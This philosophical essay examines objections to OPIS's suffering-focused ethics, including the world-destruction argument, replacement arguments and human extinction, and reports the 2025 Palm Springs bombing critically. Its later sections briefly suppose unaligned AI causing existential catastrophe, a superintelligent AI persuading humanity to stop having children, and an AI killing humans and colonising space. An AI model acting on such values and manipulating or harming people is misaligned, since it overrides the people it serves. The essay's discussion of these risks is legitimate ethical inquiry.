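# Objections to the suffering-focused ethics of OPIS, and the replies

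## What OPIS means by giving priority to suffering

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) is a Swiss non-profit association, based in Geneva, that campaigns for society to make preventing intense suffering, in humans and other animals, its highest ethical priority. Jonathan Leighton, who came to ethics from molecular biology, founded it in 2016. Its first projects aimed to relieve pain through morphine for terminal cancer patients in poorer countries and legal access to psychedelics for people with cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known. OPIS now works mainly on what it calls compassionate governance. Its long guide to the subject (OPIS, 2025) includes chapters on conflict resolution, citizens' assemblies and the regulation of AI.

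The moral view behind OPIS's work is a form of what its defenders call suffering-focused ethics. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, in a general introduction to these views, define them loosely as giving foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Such views may or may not value other things as well. Critics object that these views would oblige us to destroy the world if we could do so painlessly, that they go wrong about human extinction, and that they rest on intensities of suffering nobody can measure. Whether any of these objections apply to OPIS depends on what Leighton holds, and he departs from the textbook position in several places.

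### Negative utilitarianism and its variants

Classical utilitarians aim to maximise total happiness minus total suffering, so enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. Negative utilitarians aim instead to minimise suffering. Toby Ord writes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that, on this view, an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any available alternative, and that happiness has either no weight or much less weight than suffering.

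Ord traces the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and who saw no similar call to make a contented man happier. Popper meant this as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. R. N. Smart named the principle in a reply that attacked it as a complete theory of right action. OPIS is closer to Popper's rule than to the theory Smart attacked, because it addresses what society should put first and leaves individuals free to value happiness in their own lives.

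Ord sorts negative utilitarians by how much they think happiness counts. On the absolute version, only suffering counts, and happiness matters at most as a means of reducing it. On the lexical version, happiness also counts, but only for choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh milder suffering, but past some point no amount of happiness can. On the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can always outweigh it.

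Of these views, OPIS's most resembles the lexical threshold. Ord defines the threshold as an amount of suffering, which leaves open whether many small pains could together cross it. Tomasik (2013) defines it by the intensity of suffering that a single being feels. Suffering above that intensity is worse than any amount below it, so no number of pinpricks could be as bad as torture.

Ord considers the whole approach a non-starter and writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has supported it. The threshold idea has a better standing than that remark suggests. In *The weight of suffering*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Mogensen (2022) draws attention to an argument from plausible-looking principles about the value of populations to the conclusion that no amount of well-being can compensate for sufficiently deep suffering. Drawing attention to the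 argument does not amount to endorsing it, but anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the principles.

### xNU+

Leighton calls his own position xNU+, and OPIS explains the label on its ethics page. The "x" means that the priority is extreme or intense suffering, not pinpricks or the occasional headache. The "N" stands for negative, the older term for a focus on suffering. The "U" stands for utilitarianism, but only in the narrow sense of choosing whatever does the most good in practice, without adding suffering and happiness into one total. With the plus sign, Leighton acknowledges that people need and want to lead happy, meaningful lives, so a workable ethics has to give them room to thrive and accommodate some of their moral intuitions.

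OPIS keeps rather little of utilitarianism. A utilitarian in the usual sense ranks outcomes by adding up happiness and subtracting suffering, and calls the act with the best total right. OPIS refuses to weigh happiness against suffering in this way. It also regards the labels "right" and "wrong" as a distraction, and prefers to describe ethics as a continuous process of promoting compassion and reducing future suffering. It still takes numbers into account and, other things being equal, would act where suffering is most intense and affects the most individuals.

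OPIS's priority rests on the claim that suffering urgently needs relief, whereas there is no need to provide the happiness that a contented person lacks or that a person who was never born would have had. Knutsson and Vinding defend the same asymmetry. They argue that relieving someone who is starving is urgent, while giving more intense pleasure to someone whose life is already free of problems does not seem urgent at all, and neither does creating additional happy beings. They also observe that we use the word "emergency" for severe suffering and other major harms, and that a failure to create happiness leaves no victim who could complain.

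A classical utilitarian can grant most of this and still disagree, because something can matter a great deal without being urgent in the everyday sense of having to happen soon. Leighton (2023) argues in *The Tango of Ethics* that everything that matters ethically comes down to suffering, but he defines "matters" to mean that there is an inherent urgency to change it. Readers who use the word more broadly have no reason to accept his conclusion.

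Leighton also holds that happiness elsewhere cannot cancel intense suffering. This is a stronger claim than that suffering is more urgent, which a weak negative utilitarian could agree with while still letting enough happiness outweigh it. Leighton denies that happiness and suffering share a common scale on which they could be weighed. He distrusts sums even within suffering, and argues in a comment on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, that combining different intensities into one figure loses critical information because milder, more widespread suffering hides the worst. Pain so bad that it drives people to attempt suicide seems to him different in kind from the rest. In *The Tango of Ethics* he places extreme suffering at about 9 out of 10 and above, and he describes his underlying commitment as the idea that "existence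 does not justify extreme suffering".

Popular opinion gives this limited support. In an informal survey of 99 people, which Vinding cites in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, roughly 45 percent would not accept one minute of intense suffering in exchange for any number of happy years added to their lives. That is a large share for a single minute of suffering, but it is still a minority of a small sample, and the question was about respondents' own lives rather than about what one person may suffer for another's benefit.

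The plus sign introduces Leighton's image of two dancers. One is a detached reasoner who wants no unbearable suffering to occur anywhere. OPIS holds that, from this standpoint, the separateness of persons is an illusion and someone else's agony matters as much as one's own. The other dancer is an ordinary human being who wants to live, protect the people closest to her and find meaning in life. Leighton places the two on different ethical levels and does not try to convert one into the other, which is why his title refers to a tango.

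*The Tango of Ethics* argues that the reasoner should make concessions to the human being because people whose intuitions we override feel frustration and injustice, which are forms of suffering and can lead to conflict and far worse. OPIS adds that people need room to thrive if they are to be useful as agents of change. A strict negative utilitarian could accept both reasons, since both treat the concessions as a means of reducing suffering. If these are the only reasons, the plus in xNU+ is advice on how to minimise suffering among creatures like us, and the underlying theory is still a negative one. If the need to thrive also matters in its own right, xNU+ contains a second principle, and Leighton would have to say how much it can override.

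### Vinding's principle and the pluralists

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding reaches a similar priority by dropping one assumption of classical utilitarianism, that enough happiness could make up for any suffering, however terrible. As far as he knows, none of the founders, Bentham, Mill or Sidgwick, argued for this assumption. Vinding later gave the principle a chapter in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020).

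Vinding's argument begins with how we normally compare pleasure and pain, which is to ask the person concerned. If a climber thinks the view from the summit was worth the pain of the climb, we accept that it was. This method fails when someone finds their suffering so unbearable that nothing could ever make up for it, because we can imagine another person, in extraordinary bliss, who is equally sure that her pleasure outweighs the worst suffering there is. The two judgements contradict each other, and asking can't settle which is right. Vinding proposes to side with whoever is worst off. He argues that minimising the moments in which anyone undergoes suffering they consider beyond compensation takes precedence over everything else. He calls such suffering "black", and calls intense suffering "red" when the sufferer does not judge it this way. If a being cannot make the judgement, as with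 most animals, suffering of comparable intensity also counts as black.

He appeals to two cases. In the first, two children can either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it; one would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant. He thinks most people would spare the unwilling child, and many would still do so if a crowd of eager children were waiting. The second case is real. In 1973 a propane explosion burned two thirds of Dax Cowart's body, and doctors treated him against his will for ten months while he asked to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, but he still maintained that no happiness could compensate for what he had been through.

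Cowart's case is unusually clear because, after he recovered, he still held the view he had held in the burns ward. The principle also has to cover people who change their minds. Vinding gives priority to the sufferer's verdict even if it lasts only a brief moment. On his view, if a patient begs for death and a year later is grateful to be alive, what she suffered when she begged is still something that nothing could outweigh. One may feel that her later judgement should count too.

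Other suffering-focused writers do not judge acts by outcomes alone. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that combine a central duty to minimise suffering with duties and rights that protect life and autonomy. They also cite Ragnar Ohlsson, who in 1979 proposed a categorical ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would mean someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Knutsson himself holds that one should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well, and he doubts that we need an overarching moral theory. He argues that if every available theory sometimes recommends monstrous acts, the sensible response is to adopt none of them.

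### Pinpricks, torture and bliss

An example shows how these positions differ. A million people would each feel a pinprick, one other person would be tortured for an hour, and someone has bliss to give the million as compensation. The example assumes, purely for the arithmetic, that a pinprick is one unit of suffering and the hour of torture is 100,000. The weak negative utilitarian in the table gives a unit of suffering ten times the weight of a unit of happiness.

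| View | Torture or pinpricks, with no bliss on offer? | Allow the torture in return for bliss? | Allow the pinpricks in return for bliss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Torture | Yes, above 100,000 units | Yes, above 1 million units |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Torture | Yes, above 1 million units | Yes, above 10 million units |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Torture | Never | Never |
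| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Torture | Never | Never |
| Lexical threshold, set by intensity | Pinpricks | Never | Yes, with enough bliss |
| Sympathy for Intense Suffering | Pinpricks | Never | The principle does not forbid it |
| xNU+ | Pinpricks | Never | No formula; pinpricks are not a priority |

Everyone who adds up suffering chooses the torture over the pinpricks, since 100,000 units of suffering is less than a million. This applies to classical utilitarians as well as most negative utilitarians. Assigning the torture a higher figure doesn't avoid the result, because enough pinpricks would still outweigh it. If the torture counts as fifty million units, fifty-one million people with pricked thumbs are enough. Leighton, Vinding and the threshold theorist avoid this result because they deny that pinpricks can add up to something comparable with torture.

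The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues against negative utilitarianism with a choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone enjoys a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture while the rest feel nothing. If the population is large enough, a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering across people must choose the torture. Vinding replies, in a response published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, that the repugnant part is accepting one person's torture to spare others pinpricks. Without the bliss, a classical utilitarian would make the same trade. He adds that a classical utilitarian would also accept the century of torture in exchange for tiny pleasures, if enough people received them. Vinding is right that summing causes the problem when the bliss is removed. But Gustafsson's original case is still an objection to the absolute and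 lexical versions of negative utilitarianism, whose adherents would give up a century of bliss for everyone to avoid the pinpricks.

Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians give the same answers throughout the table. They differ only if the torture is unavoidable, in which case the lexical theorist would hand out the bliss and the absolute theorist would see no reason to. Knutsson and Vinding have a more radical reason for turning the bliss down. They find it plausible that no experience has positive value for its own sake and that a life can at best be free of flaws. If so, giving bliss to people who were already untroubled would add nothing that could compensate for the torture. They stress that a suffering-focused view does not require this claim about value.

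Which objections a view faces depends on its answers. Anyone who would choose any number of pinpricks over the torture must be able to say where ordinary pain ends and extreme suffering begins. This applies to xNU+, Vinding's principle and the lexical threshold. Anyone who refuses the torture no matter how much bliss is offered in return must explain why a future that is sure to contain such hours would be worth protecting, which matters for human extinction and for what we build into advanced AI. Classical utilitarians face neither difficulty in this form, and weak negative utilitarians face the one about the future only when their exchange rate is steep.

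Suppose the only way to prevent the hour of torture is to kill its victim painlessly the night before, against her wishes and with nobody left to mourn her. For absolute, lexical and threshold negative utilitarians, the killing is right, other things being equal. For classical utilitarians and weak negative utilitarians, it also depends on how much happiness she would otherwise have had. Vinding considers a similar case, in which the most precious person one knows either lives on through an episode of black suffering or painlessly ceases to exist, and he judges the painless end better. Knutsson can refuse to kill the victim because he rejects theories that recommend clearly immoral acts. Anyone who recognises a separate duty not to kill can also refuse. Leighton's answer depends on why the plus sign in his theory protects people's wish to live. If it does so only because thwarting that wish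 causes suffering, it doesn't protect this victim, since she will never know and nobody will miss her.

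## Would priority to suffering require destroying the world?

If it is right to kill one person painlessly to spare her an hour of torture, it seems right to kill everyone painlessly to spare them all future suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 for his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance. R. N. Smart made the same objection in English in his 1958 reply to Popper, and it has been the most common argument against negative utilitarianism since. Ord restated it in 2013, writing that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. Most of us want humanity to continue because we think there is something good in it, but a person who only wants to minimise suffering can't give that reason.

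Ord reports that Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow from a criterion of right action, but denied that he had offered one. Vinding disputes part of this history in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He cites passages in which Popper calls the fight against suffering a duty, without suggesting that only governments have it. But he and Ord agree that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind, so Smart's objection does not apply to Popper on either reading.

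The argument has four steps:

1. The right act is the one that leads to the least suffering.
2. Painlessly ending all sentient life would lead to the least suffering.
3. So anyone who could do this would have a duty to do it.
4. Plainly, nobody could have such a duty.

Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians accept the first step as it stands. Threshold theorists accept it only for suffering above the threshold, but since the future will certainly contain such suffering, the rest of the argument follows for them too. A weak negative utilitarian has to work out whether future happiness outweighs future suffering at her chosen exchange rate. A classical utilitarian also has to weigh the two, and would also have to end the world if the sum were negative.

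The second step holds only if no better option is available. Vinding points out that a button that abolished extreme suffering and let life go on might be better still, even on his own view. Smart's objection therefore applies only if the sole options are ending life and leaving it as it is.

### Why trying to end the world would backfire

Vinding accepts that minimising extreme suffering comes first, but denies that anyone could achieve this by trying to end all life. An attempt would be likely to backfire, leaving a less stable and less cooperative world whose inhabitants associated concern for suffering with mass murder. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) gives further reasons. Even a nuclear war would apparently leave survivors. If only humans died out, more wild animals would live and suffer in the space we left, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life died, beings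 that suffer could evolve again. The considerations on the other side, chiefly that humans could not spread suffering into space if they were extinct, do not make an attempt look likely to reduce suffering overall.

Ord presses the same objection on a smaller scale. He argues that if most lives contain more bad than good, then other things being equal, a murder does good, and the best healthcare system is the one that saves the fewest lives. Vinding replies that other things are far from equal. He cites a study of bereaved parents who, on average 18 years after their child's death, still had more depressive symptoms and health problems than comparable parents. He adds that a dead person can't relieve anyone's suffering. Ord had anticipated this kind of answer, writing that even if the side effects always made murder bad overall, a negative utilitarian would still have to believe that it was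 great for the person murdered. Vinding concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he says that leaving aside one's effects on others, going on living is bad because it carries a risk of extreme suffering. His practical reasons therefore condemn murder only for its effects on people other than the victim.

At least one person has used violence in the name of ending suffering. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A manifesto attributed to him, reviewed for The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), argues that people should die sooner rather than later, to prevent both their own suffering and the suffering they cause others. Bartkus called this "pro-mortalism" and linked it to efilism ("life"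 spelled backwards), a small online movement whose followers regard the suffering of sentient beings as the greatest problem in the universe. In June prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals for the bomb. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), he had posted for nearly a decade in a forum for anti-natalists, who think people should not have children.

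Efilism and pro-mortalism are not the same as negative utilitarianism, and Bartkus had other grievances. He said he was angry that he existed and wrote that he had borderline personality disorder. The efilist YouTuber known as inmendham, whose videos Bartkus had recommended, denounced the bombing the next day. Still, the manifesto relies on the second step of Smart's argument, that killing prevents suffering, and the attack is an example of what Vinding warns about. It injured four people and, because the clinic stored its embryos elsewhere, did not prevent the births Bartkus objected to. Vinding wrote in 2020 that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence.

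### A button that always works

None of this helps if the button is certain to work, kills instantly and leaves nothing behind that could ever suffer. Vinding accepts that pushing it would be right if the only alternative were for life to continue with its extreme suffering. He doubts that this is absurd. He asks readers to imagine having to watch whichever being on the planet is suffering most at this moment, and then to say with confidence that ending all life would be wrong. He also asks whether they would push a button to create a world containing such suffering. An essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering turns this second question into a test for bias, arguing that we may want our world to continue merely because it already exists and because we judge acts more harshly than omissions.

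These questions should make a critic less sure of the fourth step. They do not settle the matter, because people in an existing world want to go on living, while nobody wants anything before a world exists. Vinding says he is not treating the two buttons as morally equivalent.

He also suggests that even someone who cares only about minimising suffering should adopt a rule against trying to destroy the world. This is a sensible policy for real people, but Knutsson explains why such rules don't answer the objection. A utilitarian who follows a rule because doing so usually turns out best still holds that the right act is the one with the best results. If pushing the button has the best results, pushing it is still right, and the rule only makes her unlikely to do it. The best rule for a president may also differ from the best rule for most of us.

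### Duties not to kill

A simpler reply is to deny that minimising suffering is all that makes an act right. Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Vinding quotes, holds that no amount of bliss could justify allowing one being's lifelong torture, yet he has no doubt that trying to wipe out sentient life would be wrong, however painless the method. He distinguishes between thinking it would have been better if the world had never existed and destroying the life already here. Clark Wolf argues similarly that an obligation not to kill could override the obligation to relieve suffering, and that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

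Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, offers the analogy of an oncologist who tries to eliminate cancer in her patients but has not succeeded if they die. The analogy works only because the oncologist also wants her patients to be alive and well. A strict negative utilitarian has no such further aim, and would have to adopt one for the analogy to apply.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to recognize two fundamental needs, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. He considers it equally bad to frustrate either need. If an individual or group accepts the frustration of a fundamental need, nobody else acquires a duty. If they do not accept it and cannot help themselves, others have a provisional duty to help. But if helping would frustrate someone else's fundamental needs, his theory does not settle the case, which goes to a wider ethical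 inquiry.

Häyry applies this to what he calls the Big Red Button. Human existence brings suffering, but humankind chooses to continue, so the person at the button has no duty to press it. He thinks that if everyone agreed to let the species die out, doing so would be rational, though still not a moral duty. He is cautious about other animals as well, since they seem to have an instinct to survive.

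Häyry reaches his verdict about the button by treating humankind as a single agent that accepts its own suffering. But a prisoner under torture or an infant in agony has not accepted theirs. If we apply the procedure to the prisoner alone, others have a provisional duty to help her. Pressing the button would help her but override the will of everyone who wants to live, so the theory leaves the decision to the wider inquiry, whose content Häyry does not specify. This defeats the claim that we would be obliged to press the button, but whether we would be forbidden to press it depends on that inquiry.

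Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, thinks the revision is unnecessary. He argues that thwarting someone's wishes matters only if it leaves some conscious being worse off, and instant annihilation would leave nobody to be worse off. He concludes that killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than abolishing the human race in a millisecond, because the robbery leaves a society that suffers from it. He accepts this conclusion, though he calls it grotesquely counterintuitive. He says he would not press the button himself, because he fears it might not work and could not overcome his drive for self-preservation. His position is consistent, but it makes a good case for Häyry's second need, because it implies that a person's wish to live stops mattering once she can't notice that someone has overridden it.

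### Is the plus sign a principle or a concession?

Leighton has always refused to press the button that would destroy the world. In a passage Vinding quotes from his 2011 book, Leighton writes that we can "categorically refuse to intentionally destroy the planet", which sounds like Mayerfeld's prohibition. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he compares the "+" in xNU+ to a deontological safeguard against causing harm (one based on a rule about how to act rather than on results). He also says that any workable decision-making system has to respect people's intuitions about preserving life and not doing harm, even if this results in more extreme suffering.

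Leighton wants the safeguard so that the framework will be "viable and acceptable". He thinks the constraints are weaker when we make decisions about other animals, with whom we don't have to negotiate. And he sees nothing urgent about prolonging existence, unless cutting it short would itself cause suffering. Someone who believed that a living being has its own claim not to be killed would be unlikely to say that. These remarks suggest that the "+" is a concession to human psychology, though he wants us to hold to it as firmly as a rule.

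The difference matters in a world that is almost perfect. David Pearce, another negative utilitarian, has discussed a paradise whose only flaw is a mild, brief pain such as a pinprick. An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian would have to end that paradise to prevent the pinprick. Leighton would not, because the "x" restricts his priority to extreme suffering. But if the flaw were one person in unending torture, whom nobody could free or relieve except by ending the world, then on Leighton's view the happiness of everyone else, however many, couldn't outweigh what that person endures. A concession to human psychology does not help here, because if the end were instant and painless, nobody would have time to feel wronged or be left to find the framework unacceptable.

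Leighton does not sort acts into right and wrong, so he can decline to call pressing the button a duty. But he also writes that, all else being equal, any action that results in a future with less suffering improves the world. By that standard, pressing the button would still be an improvement, even if it is not a duty.

The "+" would block the conclusion if Leighton treated it as a moral principle. He could say that nobody may kill people who want to live, however much suffering killing them would prevent. Mayerfeld's position shows that he could say this without claiming that the happiness of billions outweighs one person's agony. But he would have to accept that some agony must go on even though someone could stop it, which is awkward because he calls extreme suffering intolerable per se. He would also have to decide whether the ban still holds when a billion people, or nearly everyone,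 are in torment.

### Replacing everyone with happier people

Critics of negative utilitarianism often prefer classical utilitarianism or a similar view. Knutsson argues that the world destruction objection gives them no reason to, because classical utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. If someone could painlessly kill everyone now alive and replace them with happier beings, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. Dale Jamieson described this objection in 1984, and philosophers have barely mentioned it since.

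Suppose ten billion people each have a well-being of +50 and no suffering, and one million others each have a well-being of −10,000. The first group contributes 500 billion and the second subtracts 10 billion, so total well-being is 490 billion. The table compares leaving these people alive with three ways of killing them all painlessly.

| Option | Total well-being | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
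| Leave everyone alive | +490 billion | 10 billion |
| Replace them with ten billion people at +60 | +600 billion | 0 |
| Replace them with ten billion people at +65 and two million at −10,000 | +630 billion | 20 billion |
| Replace them with nobody | 0 | 0 |

If the only choice is between leaving everyone alive and replacing them with ten billion people at +60, classical utilitarianism requires the killing, since 600 billion is more than 490 billion. It would require this even without the million sufferers. The present total would then be 500 billion, and ten billion contented people would still have to die to make room for slightly happier ones.

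Negative utilitarians would also choose this replacement, because it removes all the suffering. They disagree with classical utilitarians when the new population includes two million people in misery. Classical utilitarians prefer that option to the other three, even though it kills everyone now alive and doubles the suffering, while negative utilitarians consider it the worst of the four.

A classical utilitarian might answer that her theory calls for killing everyone in fewer possible situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that nobody has said how to count possible situations. The classical utilitarian might also say that replacing humanity is unlikely to be the best option in practice, given how much could go wrong, but a negative utilitarian can say the same about destroying humanity. Knutsson guesses that replacing humanity and destroying it are about equally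 likely to become optimal, and he leaves the question open.

He even finds the classical implication the more objectionable of the two. He argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. Killing to create more happiness has no such excuse. But the examples don't fully support his argument, because the vet kills the animal that is suffering and the officer shoots the attacker, while whoever presses the button mostly kills bystanders who are neither in agony nor a threat to anyone.

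His comparison works well against Ord, who is very sympathetic to utilitarianism and rejects only the priority that negative utilitarians give to suffering. It has no force against someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people to produce a better total of any kind. That person can reject both theories, and the replacement argument gives no reason to believe either.

### The good that destruction would lose

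Many people who compare the last row of the table with the second will feel that something is missing from the empty world. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, defends that feeling, though he is writing about having children rather than destroying the world. He argues that it is good in itself when "awesome lives" come to exist, meaning very good ones by whatever standard the reader prefers. People tend to think otherwise because nobody has a duty to have children, but the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood explain why there is no duty, even if the new life would have value. To remove those burdens, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you eat a certain apple. He thinks you clearly have reason not to eat it, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. If he is right, destroying the world would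 prevent a vast amount of future good as well as suffering.

Chappell also suggests that the interests of people who exist whatever we decide may count for more than those of people we might create. This would help against the replacement argument as well. If the newcomers' happiness counts for only four fifths as much as ours, ten billion of them at +60 contribute 480 billion, which is less than the 490 billion we have now. But if they were only slightly happier, at +62, they would contribute 496 billion, and the killing would again come out better.

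Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*. He suspects that awesome lives seem worth creating because we picture what they do for others, and that many people would find them less appealing if they imagined each life isolated in its own simulation. He also argues that even the best real lives contain heartbreak, failure and death. If the distant colonists would suffer these too, eating the apple prevents real harms, while their absence causes no problem for anyone. He adds that creating such lives uses resources that could have prevented extreme suffering, and that Chappell does not argue that the new happiness could make up for that suffering.

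Vinding's last point is the most secure, because it holds even if Chappell is right that awesome lives are good. The apple case is difficult for absolute negative utilitarians. They give happiness no weight, so they have no principled reason to leave the apple on the tree if the colonists would never suffer. Leighton and the threshold theorists can admit that ending an almost perfect world would be an enormous loss. But they would have to give up their central claim to say that this loss outweighs the torture of the one person in that world who suffers.

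## What the view implies for human extinction and advanced AI

Governments and companies make choices that raise or lower the chance of human extinction, even though nobody has a button that would end the world painlessly. Many of those choices now concern AI. Ord has estimated about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, will cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

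Suffering-focused ethics raises three worries about human extinction and advanced AI. It seems to put no weight on what we would lose if AI ended humanity without causing any suffering. Spreading it might encourage people who want humanity to die out. An AI given such values might act on them.

### Extinction, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

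If everyone died painlessly tonight, it would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering, whereas a cruel regime that spread across the galaxy would cause immense suffering even though humanity survived. A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, doesn't require cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a civilisation that doesn't consider the suffering involved when it exploits sentient minds for computing, simulates evolution in detail or spreads wildlife through the universe. Someone who cares mainly about survival might regard that future as a success.

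### What a painless extinction would cost

Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will, but people disagree about whether the state is bad. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years without violence.

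Many philosophers think human extinction would still be a disaster. Henry Sidgwick, the classical utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 percent of humanity dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying, because only extinction would prevent all future lives. By some estimates, the future could contain as many as 10^58 digital people. Other writers point to the loss of art and friendship, or of projects that take many generations, such as a complete science of the universe.

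Leighton can't count the missing happiness as a loss of this kind, because he sees no urgency in creating happy beings. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, opens *What We Owe the Future* by asking readers to imagine living every human life there has ever been. Leighton replies that countless lives contain torture, and that anyone reliving them would scream for the experiment to end. His reply is a good reason to remember the victims, but it doesn't show that the other lives were worth nothing.

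Leighton can use the "+" in xNU+ to object to an AI that kills people who want to live, but it gives him little basis for objecting to Torres's gentler scenario, in which people have freely stopped wanting children.

Some people who don't put suffering first share this view. Torres thinks, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the process of dying out. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on people who will exist, saw nothing wrong with humanity dying out by choice. Leighton goes further, since by his standard painless extinction would be an improvement if the future would otherwise contain extreme suffering. That claim needs more defence than the claim that nothing would be lost.

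### Whether preventing extinction reduces suffering

Even someone who cares only about suffering might want humanity to survive. Suppose a policy cuts the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe by Δp. If the catastrophe happens, it causes an amount of suffering C, and suffering R that the survivors would have prevented elsewhere goes on. If it doesn't happen, the human future contains suffering S. The policy therefore changes expected suffering for the better by

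Δp × (C + R − S).

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Both rows assume a policy that cuts the risk by one percentage point, so Δp is 0.01. The second row differs from the first only by adding a 1 percent chance that the future contains a further 90,000 units of suffering, which raises the expected value of S by 900.

| Imagined future | C | R | S | C + R − S | Effect of the policy |
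|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly humane | 50 | 200 | 100 | +150 | 1.5 units less suffering |
| The same, with a small chance of disaster | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | −750 | 7.5 units more suffering |

A 99 percent chance of the humane future is not enough to keep the result positive. A classical utilitarian would also count the happiness that survival makes possible, which could easily reverse the second result. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness can reverse it, and threshold theorists agree when the suffering is extreme.

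Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, at least when the risk does not come from AI, and they think this may hold even for people who put suffering first. Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this in a long critique. Much of their disagreement is about R and S.

DiGiovanni counts the suffering of wild animals, which Knutsson also raised, among his strongest reasons for wanting humans to survive. But he doubts that humans will help by default, and they might take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. He supposes a 0.0001 percent chance that they do this on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering, as much as humans could ever prevent on Earth. He calls the figure conservative, but it is a guess. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected addition would be a thousandth of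 an Earth's worth, and helping 1 percent of Earth's wild animals would outweigh it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if humans vanished, some other civilisation might colonise space and treat its inhabitants worse. DiGiovanni replies that someone who expects human colonisation to be bad should still prefer it only if x is greater than 1/p, where p is the probability that others colonise space if we don't, and x is how many times worse their colonisation would be than ours. If p is one quarter, theirs must be more than four times worse. This condition is even harder to meet if the other species starts millions of years after us, because it would reach less of the universe.

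Humans might also rescue beings who suffer on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse on reflection as to opposite aims. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is 10 to 1 at best, because people who want to help often also want to create more life, with more suffering as a by-product. He finds that this change alone reverses their conclusion.

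An AI that killed us could colonise space itself, so any suffering it caused there would belong in R if human survival would have prevented it. DiGiovanni suspects, very tentatively, that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. The amounts of suffering are hard to estimate, and there is so little evidence that even the sign of the result is a matter of judgement.

### Leighton's conditions for survival

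Leighton supports preventing existential catastrophes because most of them would cause widespread suffering and nobody wants to die in one. But he thinks it is reasonable to try to preserve only a future that embodies the prevention of intense suffering. He thinks effective altruists have focused so much on survival that they have neglected what survivors might go through. He would also go beyond avoiding s-risks and try to prevent all extreme suffering, as far as possible.

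The condition is hard to apply because every realistic future contains extreme suffering, and Leighton doesn't say how seriously a society must try to prevent that suffering before the society's survival is worth defending. His practical work aims to meet the condition, which means reducing S in the formula. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics* he favours a moratorium on creating any artificial system that might be conscious. People who disagree about extinction could support this moratorium, since it would remove one possible source of vast suffering whether or not it changed humanity's chances of survival.

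Leighton also wants to entrench compassionate values soon, but MacAskill argues against locking in any values yet. He thinks that the values of any time or place, including ours, would be terrible in many respects if they became permanent, and that humanity should reflect for longer, perhaps for centuries. He adds that if everyone knew value lock-in was ruled out, nobody would need to lock in their values first, so rivals would have less reason to neglect precautions against an AI takeover or to use military force.

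Leighton answers that we may not have centuries. A totalitarian government could use AI to entrench itself much sooner, and even a partial lock-in might be hard to escape. He thinks we already know the main principles: that intense suffering is terrible whoever feels it, that people have physical and emotional needs, that causing harm for the greater good goes against strong intuitions, and that cooperation usually works better than conflict. He also thinks an AI might learn its values from our behaviour, so how we treat people and animals in agony today could matter enormously.

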